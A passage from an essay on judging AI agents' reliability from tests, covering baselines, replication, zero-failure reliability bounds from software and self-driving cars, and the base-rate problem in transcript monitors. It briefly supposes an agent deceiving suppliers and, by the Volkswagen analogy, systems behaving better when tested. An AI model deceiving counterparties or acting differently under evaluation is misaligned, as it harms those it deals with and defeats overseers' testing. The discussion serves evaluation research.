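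A forecast also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. In that simulation, assuming that nothing would change did about as well over all 20 categories as the elaborate method. For the purchasing company, the baseline might be the assumption that a new agent will keep as many agreements as the last one. If a game score doesn't predict better than this assumption, it isn't worth collecting, however strong its correlations are.

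The relation also has to hold in a fresh sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined whether safety tests for agents merely measure general ability. Among the first 21 models, general ability correlated at −.45 with misalignment scores. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was .07, and for all 40 together it was −.16. With samples this small, the first two correlations differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, so the relation may not have changed. But publishing the first figure as a property of AI models would have been overconfident. Fresh samples are also harder to get for models than for people, because researchers may have to wait for companies to release new ones.

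The last precaution is to state the unit of analysis. In the same audit, correlations between ability and misalignment scores among models from a single developer averaged −.14, with some positive and some negative.

### One design in many copies

Product testing, rather than hiring, may be the right precedent. A company that runs a million instances of one configuration resembles a manufacturer that tests one design and sells many copies. Engineers test such a design by running it for a long time, counting the failures and calculating an upper limit on the failure rate, rather than by computing a correlation across units.

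Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out how far this can go for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and beforehand we considered every failure rate equally plausible. The probability that it survives another t hours is then

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could not show such reliability before a system entered service.

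If the purchasing company replays its 4,000 past negotiations and the agent never makes a ruinous mistake, the formula gives it only a 4,000/54,000, or 7%, chance of getting through the next 50,000 without one. Starting from a more optimistic view of the agent would give a higher probability, but the company would need evidence for that view from outside the test.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and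 Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving.

This precedent suits the company's situation better because it forecasts a rate for one design without needing a population of other designs, and it assumes that every copy shares the same faults. AI developers can also test faster than carmakers. A million instances working in parallel accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks, if the developer can give them realistic work and pay for the computing.

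But an AI agent differs from an aircraft system in ways that weaken the inference. A crash is easy to recognize, while someone has to judge whether an agent deceived a supplier. Suppose the agent does so once in a million negotiations, and the program that checks the transcripts raises a false alarm once in 10,000 negotiations. It will flag about 101 negotiations per million, only one of which involves deception. The agent also deals with people who change their behavior when they discover what works on it, whereas the weather doesn't change in response to an autopilot's weaknesses.

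The count of hours without failure also applies only to an unchanged design, so strictly, a new version starts from zero. Carmakers have the same difficulty when they update their driving software. To carry over any of the old hours, a developer has to show that the update did not change the relevant behavior, which is hard when a change in training can affect behavior in unrelated situations.

Even machines sometimes work differently when someone is testing them, though engineers usually assume they don't. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have confirmed the good results. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.
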